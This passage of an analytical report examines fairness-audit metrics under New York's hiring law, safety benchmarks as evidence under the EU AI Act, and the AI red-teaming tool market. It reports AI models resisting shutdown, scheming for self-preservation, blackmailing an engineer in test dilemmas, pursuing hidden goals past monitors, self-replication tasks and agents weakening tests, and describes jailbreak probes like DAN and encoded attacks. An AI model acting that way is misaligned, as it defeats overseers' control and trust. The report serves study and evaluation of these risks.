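The lower limit is calculated as if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and the tool rejected them, and the upper limit as if they all belonged to the group and the tool selected them. If another 50 people had applied in the earlier example without stating their sex, the men's rate would still be 30%.

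| Assumption about the 50 | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 40/200 = 20% | 0.67 |
| All women, all rejected | 40/250 = 16% | 0.53 |
| All women, all selected | 90/250 = 36% | 1.20 |

By this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the extreme assumption is unlikely to hold. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

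Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The law permits test data if there are too few real applications, and 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one of these, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the ratios contained no information about the tool. Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies published audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and these audits probably included results from the same analyses. Readers could not tell how much of the data in each audit came from the company that published it.

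Vendors still made broad claims. One wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published case of that auditor failing a tool. These statements make it easy to read too much into the results, though nobody has measured how many employers or job seekers believed them.

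Nearly every audit reported only the groups that the law names, though auditors were able to do more. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by people who have published audits under the law, describes criteria that cover the company's governance and an assessment of risks as well as the impact ratios. The company Eticas instead tailored its broader auditing framework to the law's requirements to make a product called ITACA_144, so the law determined what the tool would check. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) explain this decision in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They also published a list of the law's limitations, including the groups it covers and its metrics, so they knew what they were leaving out.

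### A regulator that missed violations

Weak enforcement gave employers little reason to do even the required minimum. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that DCWP had found one potential violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17 among the same companies.

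That gap suggests that the impact ratio is not to blame for all of the law's failures. If nobody checks, employers can ignore even a well-chosen metric. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The law remained in force in 2026, without a minimum ratio.

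### Whether a simple metric helped

Calculating the impact ratio takes only counts of applicants and a division, and US employers already knew the ratio from federal law. The four-fifths rule is older than AIF360 and Fairlearn, so the toolkits cannot have led the city to choose it. A familiar formula probably made it easier to require audits at all. Legislators did not have to settle what fairness means, and small audit firms could offer the service immediately. A common formula also let Gerchick and colleagues compare 116 audits and expose their defects, which would have been much harder if every company had picked its own measure.

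Under the law's formula, the most selected group is always the basis for comparison, so no ratio can exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as that basis.

The familiar metric also had a drawback for employers. Lawyers use the same ratio in discrimination cases, so an employer could easily see how a bad result might be used against it. A vaguer audit would have been safer to publish but less informative. Wright and colleagues suggest two changes, neither of which would require a more sophisticated metric. Lawmakers could set a minimum ratio, or they could consider a safe harbour, which would protect companies from liability if they disclose their results.

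Nobody knows whether the law reduced discrimination, because comparable figures from before it are not available and many employers publish nothing. Wright and colleagues thought its most likely benefit was making employers stop and discuss what their tools do. One company told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. That removes any bias in the software from the New York decisions, but the people who replaced it may be more or less biased, and the law does not require an audit of them.

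It is also unknown whether work on impact ratios displaced work on predicting job performance. In terms of the multitask model, the law rewards work on impact ratios but not work on predicting performance, but no study has compared how much of either kind of testing employers did before and after 2023. New methods at least go beyond group averages. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes software that looks for bias in individual decisions and recommends that a person review the suspicious ones. The paper also describes this approach as compatible with the impact ratios that New York requires.

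## Safety benchmarks as evidence of compliance for general-purpose AI

A hiring tool does one job, so New York could pick one ratio for auditors to calculate. The large language models behind chatbots can draft a contract, write software or explain a chemical reaction, and nobody can list everything people will do with them. The EU's AI Act calls them general-purpose models and places its strictest duties on developers of those with "systemic risk", usually identified by the amount of computing used to train them.

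The Act states these duties broadly, and a Code of Practice fills in the detail. According to *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), developers who follow the Code must look for severe risks before and during development, estimate how likely and how serious they are, reduce them, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. The Code names four such risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. It also lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities for developers to evaluate. A capability is something a model can do, such as finding a security hole, and a propensity is something it tends to do, such as making up facts.

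Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the Code. Signatories must then give the EU's AI Office a framework describing how they manage these risks (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, has sections on reporting about each model, updating those reports and allocating staff and money to safety.

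xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which follows the Code's list of risks, mentions several kinds of evidence: sets of questions, simulated attacks, expert interviews and "human uplift studies", which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. An uplift study needs volunteers, specialists and a task that is safe to attempt, whereas a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, needs only the model and some computing time. Many benchmarks are free to download, and developers already use them. Prandi and colleagues found one general-knowledge exam, MMLU, in the public documents of all five developers they reviewed.

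### From a legal principle to a score

In 2024, companies were already selling advice on complying with the AI Act, but the free tools were mostly questionnaires. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov et al., 2024) offered developers a suite of benchmarks they could run. The researchers, some of whom worked for the company LatticeFlow AI, collected every requirement in the Act that might apply to a language model, translated these into technical requirements, and searched the research literature for matching benchmarks. They then ran the suite on 12 models.

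COMPL-AI derives a requirement for "robustness and resilience" from the Act's principle of technical robustness and safety, and tests it partly with the BoolQ Contrast Set. A model reads a short passage and answers yes-or-no questions about it, including versions that people have edited slightly, usually to change the correct answer. If a passage says that a ferry is free for cyclists but not for cars, "Can cyclists travel free?" might become "Can drivers travel free?" A model that relies on superficial cues will tend to miss the difference. COMPL-AI uses the share of correct answers to measure part of what the law means by robustness. This score is reasonable evidence of how carefully a model reads, but weak evidence of how it would behave as part of a power grid's control system, a use that the Act treats as high-risk.

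Some principles received no score. The Act requires "appropriate traceability and explainability", but Guldimann and colleagues found no suitable tools for measuring explainability, and the word "appropriate" does not specify how much a developer must provide. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), which summarises the suite, shows no technical test under human agency. Guldimann and colleagues also set aside accountability, because the Act mentions it as a principle without defining it. They found benchmarks for privacy but considered them too simplistic to support firm conclusions.

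None of the 12 models met all the requirements. The smaller ones generally did poorly on robustness and safety, and almost all struggled with fairness and diversity. Guldimann and colleagues suspected that developers had concentrated on capabilities at the expense of these properties, and expected the Act to correct the imbalance. On that view, a compliance tool steers developers toward neglected properties, but only those that have a test. The researchers published the gaps in test coverage, hoping that regulators and scientists would fill them, and stated that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software.

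### What 194,955 questions cover

Prandi and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting from benchmarks that developers already used and asking which of the Code's capabilities and propensities these covered. They chose six benchmarks, with 194,955 questions in total, and left out tests of pure coding or mathematical skill. Five came from the developers' public documents. The sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, was a newer collection of difficult questions written by experts.

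The collection was too large to label by hand, so specialists in AI safety, ethics and regulation labelled a sample of 597 questions, marking every capability and propensity that each one tested. The researchers then had three language models label the same sample. The labels from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the specialists' most closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers then used Gemini to label the full collection.

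The table gives some of the results. The last column averages the six benchmarks' shares, which keeps the largest benchmark from dominating. One question can count toward several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Category in the Code | Questions | Average share per benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
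| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

Hallucination accounts for 54% of the questions and bias for 29%, but these percentages overstate how much scrutiny even these two properties receive. More than four fifths of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where a wrong answer to an exam question counts as a hallucination, although the model may not know the answer. The BBQ benchmark supplies 96% of the bias questions, so the tests mostly measure bias related to the nine characteristics that BBQ covers.

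Prandi and colleagues also grouped the categories under the Code's four main risks. They assigned 844 questions to loss of control. Of these, 813 concerned misalignment with human intent, and most of those tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model can answer such questions correctly and still disobey its operator. Only the other 31 questions concerned autonomy, self-reasoning and power-seeking.

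Some of Gemini's labels look doubtful. It classified 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, an academic exam, as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. The zeros are more credible, but they result largely from the choice of benchmarks, since an exam question cannot show whether a model would copy itself to another computer. The six benchmarks also leave out a test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, although the researchers list it among the tests in use, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported using it. The figure of 17 CBRN questions therefore understates what those two companies tested. Prandi and colleagues knew that developers also commission confidential evaluations from outside specialists, but argue that this work does not count as public evidence of compliance. That is a fair point about accountability, but it does not show that developers neglected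 the testing.

They also write that the dominance of three propensities "crowds out" the evaluation of other risks, but their study did not measure how much effort went into evaluations. Their historical explanation is more plausible. People worried about visible failures such as bias and misinformation long before highly autonomous models existed, and built tests for them.

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AIR-BENCH 2024*, extracted 45 risk categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, then checked three leading safety benchmarks against them. HEx-PHI covered 23 categories, HarmBench 12 and SALAD-Bench 32. All three omitted automated decision-making, such as letting a model decide who gets a loan, even though EU, US and Chinese rules all address it.

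Zeng and colleagues then filled the gaps by writing 5,694 prompts with the help of language models and human reviewers. In one prompt, the model must act as a bank's assistant and decide on a customer's application for $50,000. The rules determined what AIR-Bench would test, and one research team was enough to produce it. However, AIR-Bench measures only how often a model refuses. Among 22 models, the average refusal rate ranged from 15% to 89%. A model that refused every request would score 100%, though the researchers acknowledge that complete refusal may not be ideal. Even when the benchmark covers a category, a regulator learns little about that category's most dangerous cases, because a refusal test does not measure what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards.

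### Tests for agents

The available tests have changed since those counts, and many newer benchmarks examine agents, which are language models that can use tools, run code and carry out a task over many steps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 that appeared between April 2023 and March 2026. The six that deal mainly with autonomy and control all date from 2025 or 2026.

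These six include tests of two capabilities for which Prandi and colleagues found no questions. RepliBench has 86 tasks related to self-replication, such as copying a model's weights out of a computer system and renting computing power. SHADE-Arena gives an agent a hidden harmful goal and measures whether it can pursue that goal without a monitor noticing. Another study ran more than 100,000 trials to see whether models would interfere with a mechanism for shutting them down. xAI's Grok 4 did so in 97% of its trials.

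All six, and 34 of the full 40, run in sandboxes, which are isolated environments where an agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. This is partly a precaution, since testing self-replication on the open internet could be dangerous. Twenty-eight of the 40 use rule-based scoring, in which a program checks whether the agent called a forbidden tool or changed a protected file. This method is practical because it gives the same verdict every time, but it can catch only actions that someone thought to forbid beforehand. An agent may also behave well in a sandbox only because it lacks the tools or the skill to misbehave.

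Small changes in the test setting can greatly change a benchmark's results. In one of the six benchmarks, which tests whether models scheme to preserve themselves, removing one tool reduced the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. A developer could truthfully report either rate. Li and colleagues also found no benchmark devoted mainly to robustness, which includes whether an agent behaves as safely when someone rephrases a request.

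A model's safety ranking also depends on the benchmark. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four of the tests. Grok 4.20 was the least safe on a test of harmful requests, completing 74% by the test's measure, but the safest on AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of breaking rules to meet a target, 12%, but every AgentDojo attack succeeded against it. Rankings across the four tests agreed no better than chance, with a coefficient of concordance of 0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

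Some disagreement is unsurprising, because refusing a criminal's request and ignoring instructions in a malicious email are different skills. One of the four tests contributed almost nothing to the ranking, since 10 of the 12 models scored zero on it. Even so, a developer that can choose its own benchmark could pick one that makes its model look safe. A regulator who receives a single score should ask which other benchmarks the developer ran.

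### What developers put in their frameworks

Coverage counts describe the available tests, but they do not show which tests a developer ran, which results affected a release, or what the developer would have examined if other tests had existed. Companies' safety frameworks are better evidence of developers' choices, although they record only what companies have promised to do.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI had helped G42, which placed third, write its framework.

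Some companies say that measurability affects which risks they include in their frameworks. OpenAI and Meta list "measurable" among their criteria, alongside others such as severity. Cohere excludes autonomy and self-replication, partly because the research lacks mature methods and clear accounts of how harm would occur. This is direct evidence that a shortage of good tests can keep a risk out of a company's framework, though Cohere also doubted that the evidence of real-world harm was strong enough. OpenAI tracks several risks of this kind despite its measurability criterion, including self-replication and deliberate underperformance on tests.

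Companies' frameworks are not full of benchmark scores, which suggests that convenient benchmarks do not dominate their decisions. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for setting numerical thresholds of risk, and none set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as the share of attacks that may succeed. Google DeepMind even removed a number from its framework. One version gave a doubling in the pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration, and the next referred only to "substantially accelerating" progress.

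Vague commitments benefit a company because outsiders cannot easily show that it has broken them. California now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Employers in New York had a similar reason to avoid publishing a low impact ratio. In both cases, precise measures can discourage disclosure by making failure visible.

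### xAI's honesty threshold

xAI did set a number. In August 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) covered two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. For the second, it adopted a benchmark called MASK and allowed a model's release if its dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2", according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

MASK pressures a model to say something false and compares its statement with its answer to a neutral question. *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems* describes scenarios that include professional communication, statistical reporting and requests for disinformation, and 1,000 of the scenarios are public. AI Lab Watch objected that this has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". That goes a little too far, because a model that readily deceives its users may also deceive the people overseeing it. But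 a model could report every statistic honestly and still resist being shut down. The threshold was also lenient, because it let a model lie in almost half the scenarios.

A coda to the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that, a week after publishing the framework, xAI announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI still released the model, arguing that the result did not raise serious concerns because the model was less capable than Grok 4 of tasks with dangerous uses and few people would use it as a general assistant. Those arguments may have some merit, but xAI used them in place of its stated test after the model had failed it.

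xAI's use of MASK, an honesty benchmark, to address loss of control is the closest example here of a developer choosing which property to demonstrate because a tool existed for it. MASK was free and public and produced a single number, while loss of control has no agreed measure. But we can only infer that xAI chose MASK for convenience, because it may have considered honesty the best available substitute for measuring loss of control directly.

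In December 2025, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) still referred to quantitative thresholds. The version in force since 30 June 2026 does not mention MASK or give any number when it discusses loss of control. It refers instead to "a set of benchmarks", simulated deployments in sandboxes and monitoring after release. xAI says it measures deception because a tendency to deceive might make loss of control worse. This explains why it would test honesty, but not why the limit would be one half.

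The newer framework covers the Code's four risks instead of the original two, so the rules appear to have broadened what xAI examines. The company also describes a wider range of evidence for loss of control. However, outsiders could not check a model against the 2026 text as they could against the old threshold. They could tell that Grok Code Fast 1 had missed that threshold because xAI had published both the limit and the score.

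### When training improves only the score

When a regulator rewards good results on a benchmark that measures something relevant, the developer may train the model on similar cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied the effects of such training in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic had earlier found that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

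The researchers tried different ways to train this behaviour out of older Claude models. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. By contrast, training a model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though those dilemmas are very different from the situations in the test. Models also improved when trained on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should act and why.

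A regulator who saw only the test score would have credited the narrow training too. Similarly, in the aircraft software experiments, a model checker could achieve almost complete coverage with tests that found few faults. In both cases, optimising for the measure made it less informative.

The experiment covered one company's older models and was designed to find effective training, so it does not show that developers train models to pass safety tests for regulators. In a similar case involving tests of ability, Prandi and colleagues point out that OpenAI used data from two mathematics benchmarks in training GPT-4, according to its technical report. Developers could also train on a safety benchmark whose questions are public, deliberately or by accident.

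### Making benchmarks more dependable

Benchmarks have advantages over the alternatives. Anyone with access to a model can repeat the test, and a regulator can compare many models on identical questions at little cost. Zeng and colleagues published every prompt, answer and grade, so other researchers can dispute individual verdicts. An expert's opinion that a model is safe is much harder to check. Prandi and colleagues criticize benchmarks but still recommend that regulators use them alongside attacks by human testers, monitoring and other evidence.

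McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, propose to manage the weaknesses of benchmarks much as engineers manage the risks of a machine. Their system, BenchRisk, lists 57 ways in which a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision, and 196 measures that make this less likely or less harmful. Each possible failure has a severity and a likelihood between 0 and 1, and

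risk = severity × likelihood.

One such failure is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like and adjust their models until they pass. Its severity is 0.8 and its likelihood starts at 1, so the initial risk is 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, restricts on-demand testing. McGregor and colleagues estimate that this cuts the likelihood by 70%, to 0.3. The risk falls to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and AILuminate receives the difference, 0.56 points. BenchRisk adds up such reductions and converts them to scores out of 100 for five qualities, including correctness, consistency and longevity (how well a benchmark will stay useful over time).

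Most of the 26 benchmarks that McGregor and colleagues assessed scored very low on longevity. BBQ and TruthfulQA, two of the six that Prandi and colleagues examined, scored 0, and AIR-Bench scored 4. McGregor and colleagues attribute this mainly to the purpose of the benchmarks. Academic researchers publish their questions so that others can replicate the results, but developers can then train on them, which makes later scores less trustworthy. AILuminate, which keeps its grading system private, scored 75. As a compromise, a regulator or an independent laboratory could keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, much as Anthropic used separate audits to check its training.

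BenchRisk relies heavily on judgement. Experts estimated the severities and likelihoods, and five reviewers who scored BBQ separately reached only moderate agreement. AILuminate, which had the highest average score, shares an author with BenchRisk. In future versions, benchmark makers will report their own precautions without having to supply evidence, so a regulator would need to verify those claims before relying on the score.

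A good BenchRisk score also does not mean that a benchmark tests something important. McGregor and colleagues note that any benchmark could score well on comprehensiveness if its stated scope went no further than its questions. This is sensible, since an accurately described narrow test is better than a broad one that misleads. BenchRisk therefore has the same limit as tool qualification in aviation. It can help a regulator decide whether to trust an honesty score, but not whether to accept honesty as evidence about loss of control.

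## The market for AI testing and compliance products

Many safety benchmarks are free to download, but a company that wants to offer its customers a chatbot still has to test its own system, repeat the tests after every update, and turn the results into evidence that a customer or regulator will accept. By late 2026, vendors were selling software for all three tasks.

### What vendors sell and who buys it

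Red-teaming scanners attack an AI system automatically and record which attacks succeed. Promptfoo, one of the most popular, suits companies that build applications on someone else's language model. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that testing for security and safety risks was the biggest obstacle to releasing AI products, especially at large companies. They report that more than 350,000 developers have used the software, including teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500.

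Evaluation frameworks run benchmarks in a standard way so researchers can compare models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, built a free one called Inspect. A companion library, Inspect Evals, supplies ready-made benchmarks. The library's users include UK AISI, METR, RAND and the US government's testing centre, CAISI, according to *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal by Arcadia Impact, which helped found the library. These organisations mostly want to know what a model can do, whereas Promptfoo's customers want to know whether their own product is ready for release.

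Monitoring products track AI systems after release. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) describes a Fiddler product that traces the decisions of AI agents, flags invented answers and changes in behaviour, and keeps records for auditors. Companies buy such products because an agent that has a valid password and uses only approved tools can still make bad decisions or claim to have finished work it never did.

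Other software maps evidence to the requirements of laws and standards. The Munich startup trail ML automates assessments under the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard on how organisations manage AI) and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The EU gained powers to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, but the unit responsible has 36 staff. Stan (2026), in *Collibra acquires Munich's trail ML to automate AI governance*, argues that automated compliance sells because companies have heavy obligations but face few checks.

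Scanners have also begun to map their tests to legal requirements. For example, a developer can run all the tests that Promptfoo links to Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI such as harmful manipulation, instead of choosing tests one by one. But whether a company breaks Article 5 depends largely on what it does with its system, and a scanner checks only the system's answers. The vendor also chose which tests to link to the article, so the label does not mean that a regulator accepts them as evidence.

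### What the test catalogues contain

The catalogues of four widely used tools show which properties a developer can test without writing new tests. The counts below come from Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins*; NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration*, which lists the probes in the free scanner garak; Microsoft's *Loading Built-in Datasets*, which covers its free toolkit PyRIT; and UK AISI's *Inspect Evals*.

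Each entry counts once, under the property that its name or short description suggests it mainly tests. Tests that ask for dangerous help, such as instructions for a bomb, count as harmful content, because a refusal does not show what the model could do. Tests for excessive refusal, slurs and hate speech also count as harmful content. "Dangerous capabilities" covers only tests of whether a model can carry out a dangerous task or has dangerous knowledge. Everything that Inspect Evals lists as "scheming" counts as deception, although some of those tests measure ability. None of the makers sorts its tests exactly this way, and a few entries could reasonably go elsewhere.

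| Property | Promptfoo | garak | PyRIT | Inspect Evals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and hidden instructions | 11 | 89 | 3 | 3 |
| Data leakage | 24 | 24 | 3 | 0 |
| Bias | 14 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Harmful content | 37 | 27 | 47 | 6 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Deception or scheming | 3 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Other | 68 | 38 | 6 | 80 |
| Total | 157 | 178 | 65 | 109 |

The sizes of the columns are not comparable, because a Promptfoo entry generates attacks on demand, while an entry in PyRIT or Inspect Evals may hold thousands of fixed questions. PyRIT can also do more than its three jailbreak data sets suggest, since it stores attack techniques separately and combines them with any data set. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* lists nine ready-made scenarios, including one for jailbreaks and one for encoded messages.

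Even so, the three scanners have no tests of dangerous capabilities, while Inspect Evals includes tests of hacking, hazardous scientific knowledge and the ability to talk another model into handing over money. The Promptfoo test closest to measuring deception checks whether a coding agent weakens the tests it is supposed to pass instead of fixing the code.

But 80 of the 109 entries in the government's tool fall under "other", and most of those test programming, reasoning or general knowledge. The tool has no benchmark devoted to data leakage, though one on agent security includes data theft. A company worried about exposing its customers' records would learn more from Promptfoo or garak.

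This division probably reflects what each user can fix. A bank that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can restrict which accounts the chatbot opens, but cannot remove the model's knowledge of chemistry. Promptfoo tells people testing a bare model to skip its access-control tests, which apply only to a finished application. Sales incentives alone cannot explain the gap, because the free tools garak and PyRIT have it too.

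Before its sale, Promptfoo had raised more than $23 million, and investors reportedly valued it at $86 million in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*. Arcadia Impact, by contrast, had to ask donors for $50,000 to keep the Inspect Evals library running. By November 2026, a London nonprofit called Generality Labs was maintaining the library, according to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). A bank will pay to avoid leaking its own data, but finding out that a model can help with a cyberattack mostly benefits people who aren't customers.

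### Tests for particular industries

Judging by their labels, 52 of the 157 entries in Promptfoo's test catalogue concern a particular industry, such as pharmacy, insurance or telecommunications. One checks whether a system calculates drug doses correctly for a patient's weight, and another checks what a phone company's chatbot tells callers about emergency services. If vendors favour generic properties because the same check fits every customer, commercial catalogues should contain few specialised tests, and Promptfoo's does not fit that prediction.

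Many of these tests cite a law. Eight of the 14 bias tests concern housing, where US law bans discrimination in advertising, lending and sales. This suggests that a specific legal duty can create a market for a specific test. Promptfoo uses trained models to generate its attacks, so language models may also have made such tests cheaper to write.

### How to read a scanner's results

The number of tests in a catalogue is a poor measure of their variety. Twenty of garak's probes prompt a model to repeat a forbidden message in different codes, including Morse and Braille. Another 19 belong to a family named after "DAN", a well-known prompt used to make a chatbot play a character without rules.

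This affects the main score. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, a service built on PyRIT, rates a system by its attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attacks / all attacks.

Suppose a scanner tries 100 attacks and 20 succeed, a success rate of 20%. If the scanner's vendor then adds 100 variations on a trick the system already resists, the rate falls to 10%, although the system is no safer. A buyer can compare two rates only if they come from the same set of attacks.

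A low attack success rate can also reflect a lack of ability. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* gives the example of an old GPT-3 model that was vulnerable to only two kinds of encoded attack, while the newer ChatGPT was much more vulnerable. The old model probably passed because it could not decode most of the messages.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, assessed Microsoft's PyRIT toolkit in *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) and found that it tests how a model responds, not what a working agent does. In one kind of test, PyRIT tells the model that it has temporary administrator rights, revokes them, and then asks it to open a restricted database. The log shows whether the model agreed, but not whether an agent could have opened a real database, because the roles and permissions exist only in the conversation. The group also found PyRIT weak at analysing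 behaviour over long periods.

Vendors have been adding tests for AI agents. Microsoft (2025) added tests to its service that check whether agents take prohibited actions or leak sensitive data, and Promptfoo's catalogue has 15 entries for coding agents alone. The catalogues therefore change over time, and they seem to follow what customers are deploying.

Buyers can still assume that a tool's catalogue of tests covers a whole safety property. *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), a tutorial from the security company NVISO, selects three Promptfoo plugins to achieve "complete test coverage" of an application's access control. The plugins check whether the application lets people use functions, data or roles that they shouldn't. They can't reveal that the access rules give a role too much power, because the tool assumes those rules are correct. A single tutorial doesn't show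 how common this mistake is.

### What auditors could not find

A scanner helps once someone has decided what to test. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) studied what else auditors need. Between August 2022 and September 2023, they collected 390 tools for auditing AI, including software and guidance documents. They also interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build auditing tools, at 24 organisations ranging from large technology companies to newsrooms.

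| Purpose of the tool | Number |
|---|---|
| Setting and managing standards | 184 |
| Analysing performance | 116 |
| Discovering harms | 43 |
| Collecting data from outside | 42 |
| Organising action in response to an audit | 13 |
| Giving auditors access to models or data | 12 |
| Communicating results | 2 |

The numbers add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools fit two categories. The largest category is less useful than its size suggests, because it includes 75 documents that merely state principles and only 8% of its tools come with any code or data.

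Auditors told Ojewale and colleagues that their hardest problems were outside evaluation. They wanted data that the audited company had not selected for them, and one said that companies usually let in only people "willing to say nice things". Journalists wrote their own programs to collect data from websites, which broke whenever a site changed. A government auditor estimated that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a data set meant. The researchers found no tool designed for that job, and no public registry of audit reports.

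For-profit companies built 75% of the tools that give auditors controlled access to a system, but only 19% of the tools for collecting data independently. Auditors worried that a company could use its own access tool to decide what they saw. Some also feared legal action if they gathered the data themselves.

Evaluation tools covered a narrow range of properties. Of the performance tools, 63 measured accuracy or safety, 33 were designed to explain a model's decisions and 27 measured fairness. Only two supported qualitative analysis. Some auditors complained that templates concentrated on fairness, and they wanted help with privacy and transparency.

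The study recruited its interviewees through professional contacts, held 22 of its 27 interviews in North America, and ended before much of the current market existed. It still shows that tools are scarcest for communicating an audit's results, giving auditors access to models and data, and organising a response. It is less clear whether the supply of evaluation tools caused auditors to neglect that work, since the auditors mostly described lacking access, money and legal protection.

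### The acquisitions of 2026

Larger companies spent 2026 buying the makers of these products.

| Announced | Buyer | Company bought | What the buyer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Security testing and compliance records in its platform for AI agents |
| September | Beacon Software | Haize Labs | A research group to make AI reliable in the companies it owns |
| October | Collibra | trail ML | Automated assessments and a way to block forbidden actions |
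| November | CrowdStrike | Fiddler and Dreadnode | Monitoring of agents and attacks on them before release |

OpenAI (2026) said it would build Promptfoo into Frontier, its platform for companies that use AI "coworkers". It listed the risks it wanted customers to find: hidden instructions, jailbreaks, data leaks, misuse of tools, and agents that break company policy. Promptfoo already tested for most of these. OpenAI also promised reports to help customers meet compliance demands. The list does not include scheming or dangerous capabilities, but the announcement was about a business product, so it does not show what OpenAI tests in its own models.

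CrowdStrike, a security company, agreed to pay a reported $400 million for Fiddler and $95 million for Dreadnode. Dreadnode's software runs more than 100 known attacks and maps the results to NIST's framework and a widely used list of security risks. Dreadnode's chief executive, Brad Palm, told Otto that the people best equipped to find failures "think like attackers". That approach is good for finding jailbreaks but less helpful for finding a system that treats loan applicants unfairly without being attacked, although Fiddler's monitoring may catch some failures of that kind.

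Haize Labs changed direction most. It had tested models for the leading AI developers and sold its tools to large companies. Dina (2026), in *Beacon buys Haize Labs to stop its AI agents going wrong*, reports that the Haize Labs team will now serve Beacon's 45 software companies, whose customers include campgrounds and construction firms. Those customers may get more reliable software, but AI developers may have one fewer outside tester.

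Nobody seems to have measured whether a change of owner affects which properties a tool tests. A model developer that owns a testing tool may hesitate to add a test that its own models fail and a competitor's pass, but unlike an independent vendor, it can see inside its models and fix what the tests find. Webster and D'Angelo promised that Promptfoo would stay open source and keep supporting other developers' models. OpenAI's *Red teaming* still directs people to the free version while offering large customers a managed service.

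Because the code is open, a researcher could compare Promptfoo's catalogue before and after the sale, using garak's over the same period as a control, and check whether new tests are harder for some developers' models than for others. The comparison would be incomplete, because many of Promptfoo's plugins generate their attacks on the company's own servers.

### The allegations against Delve

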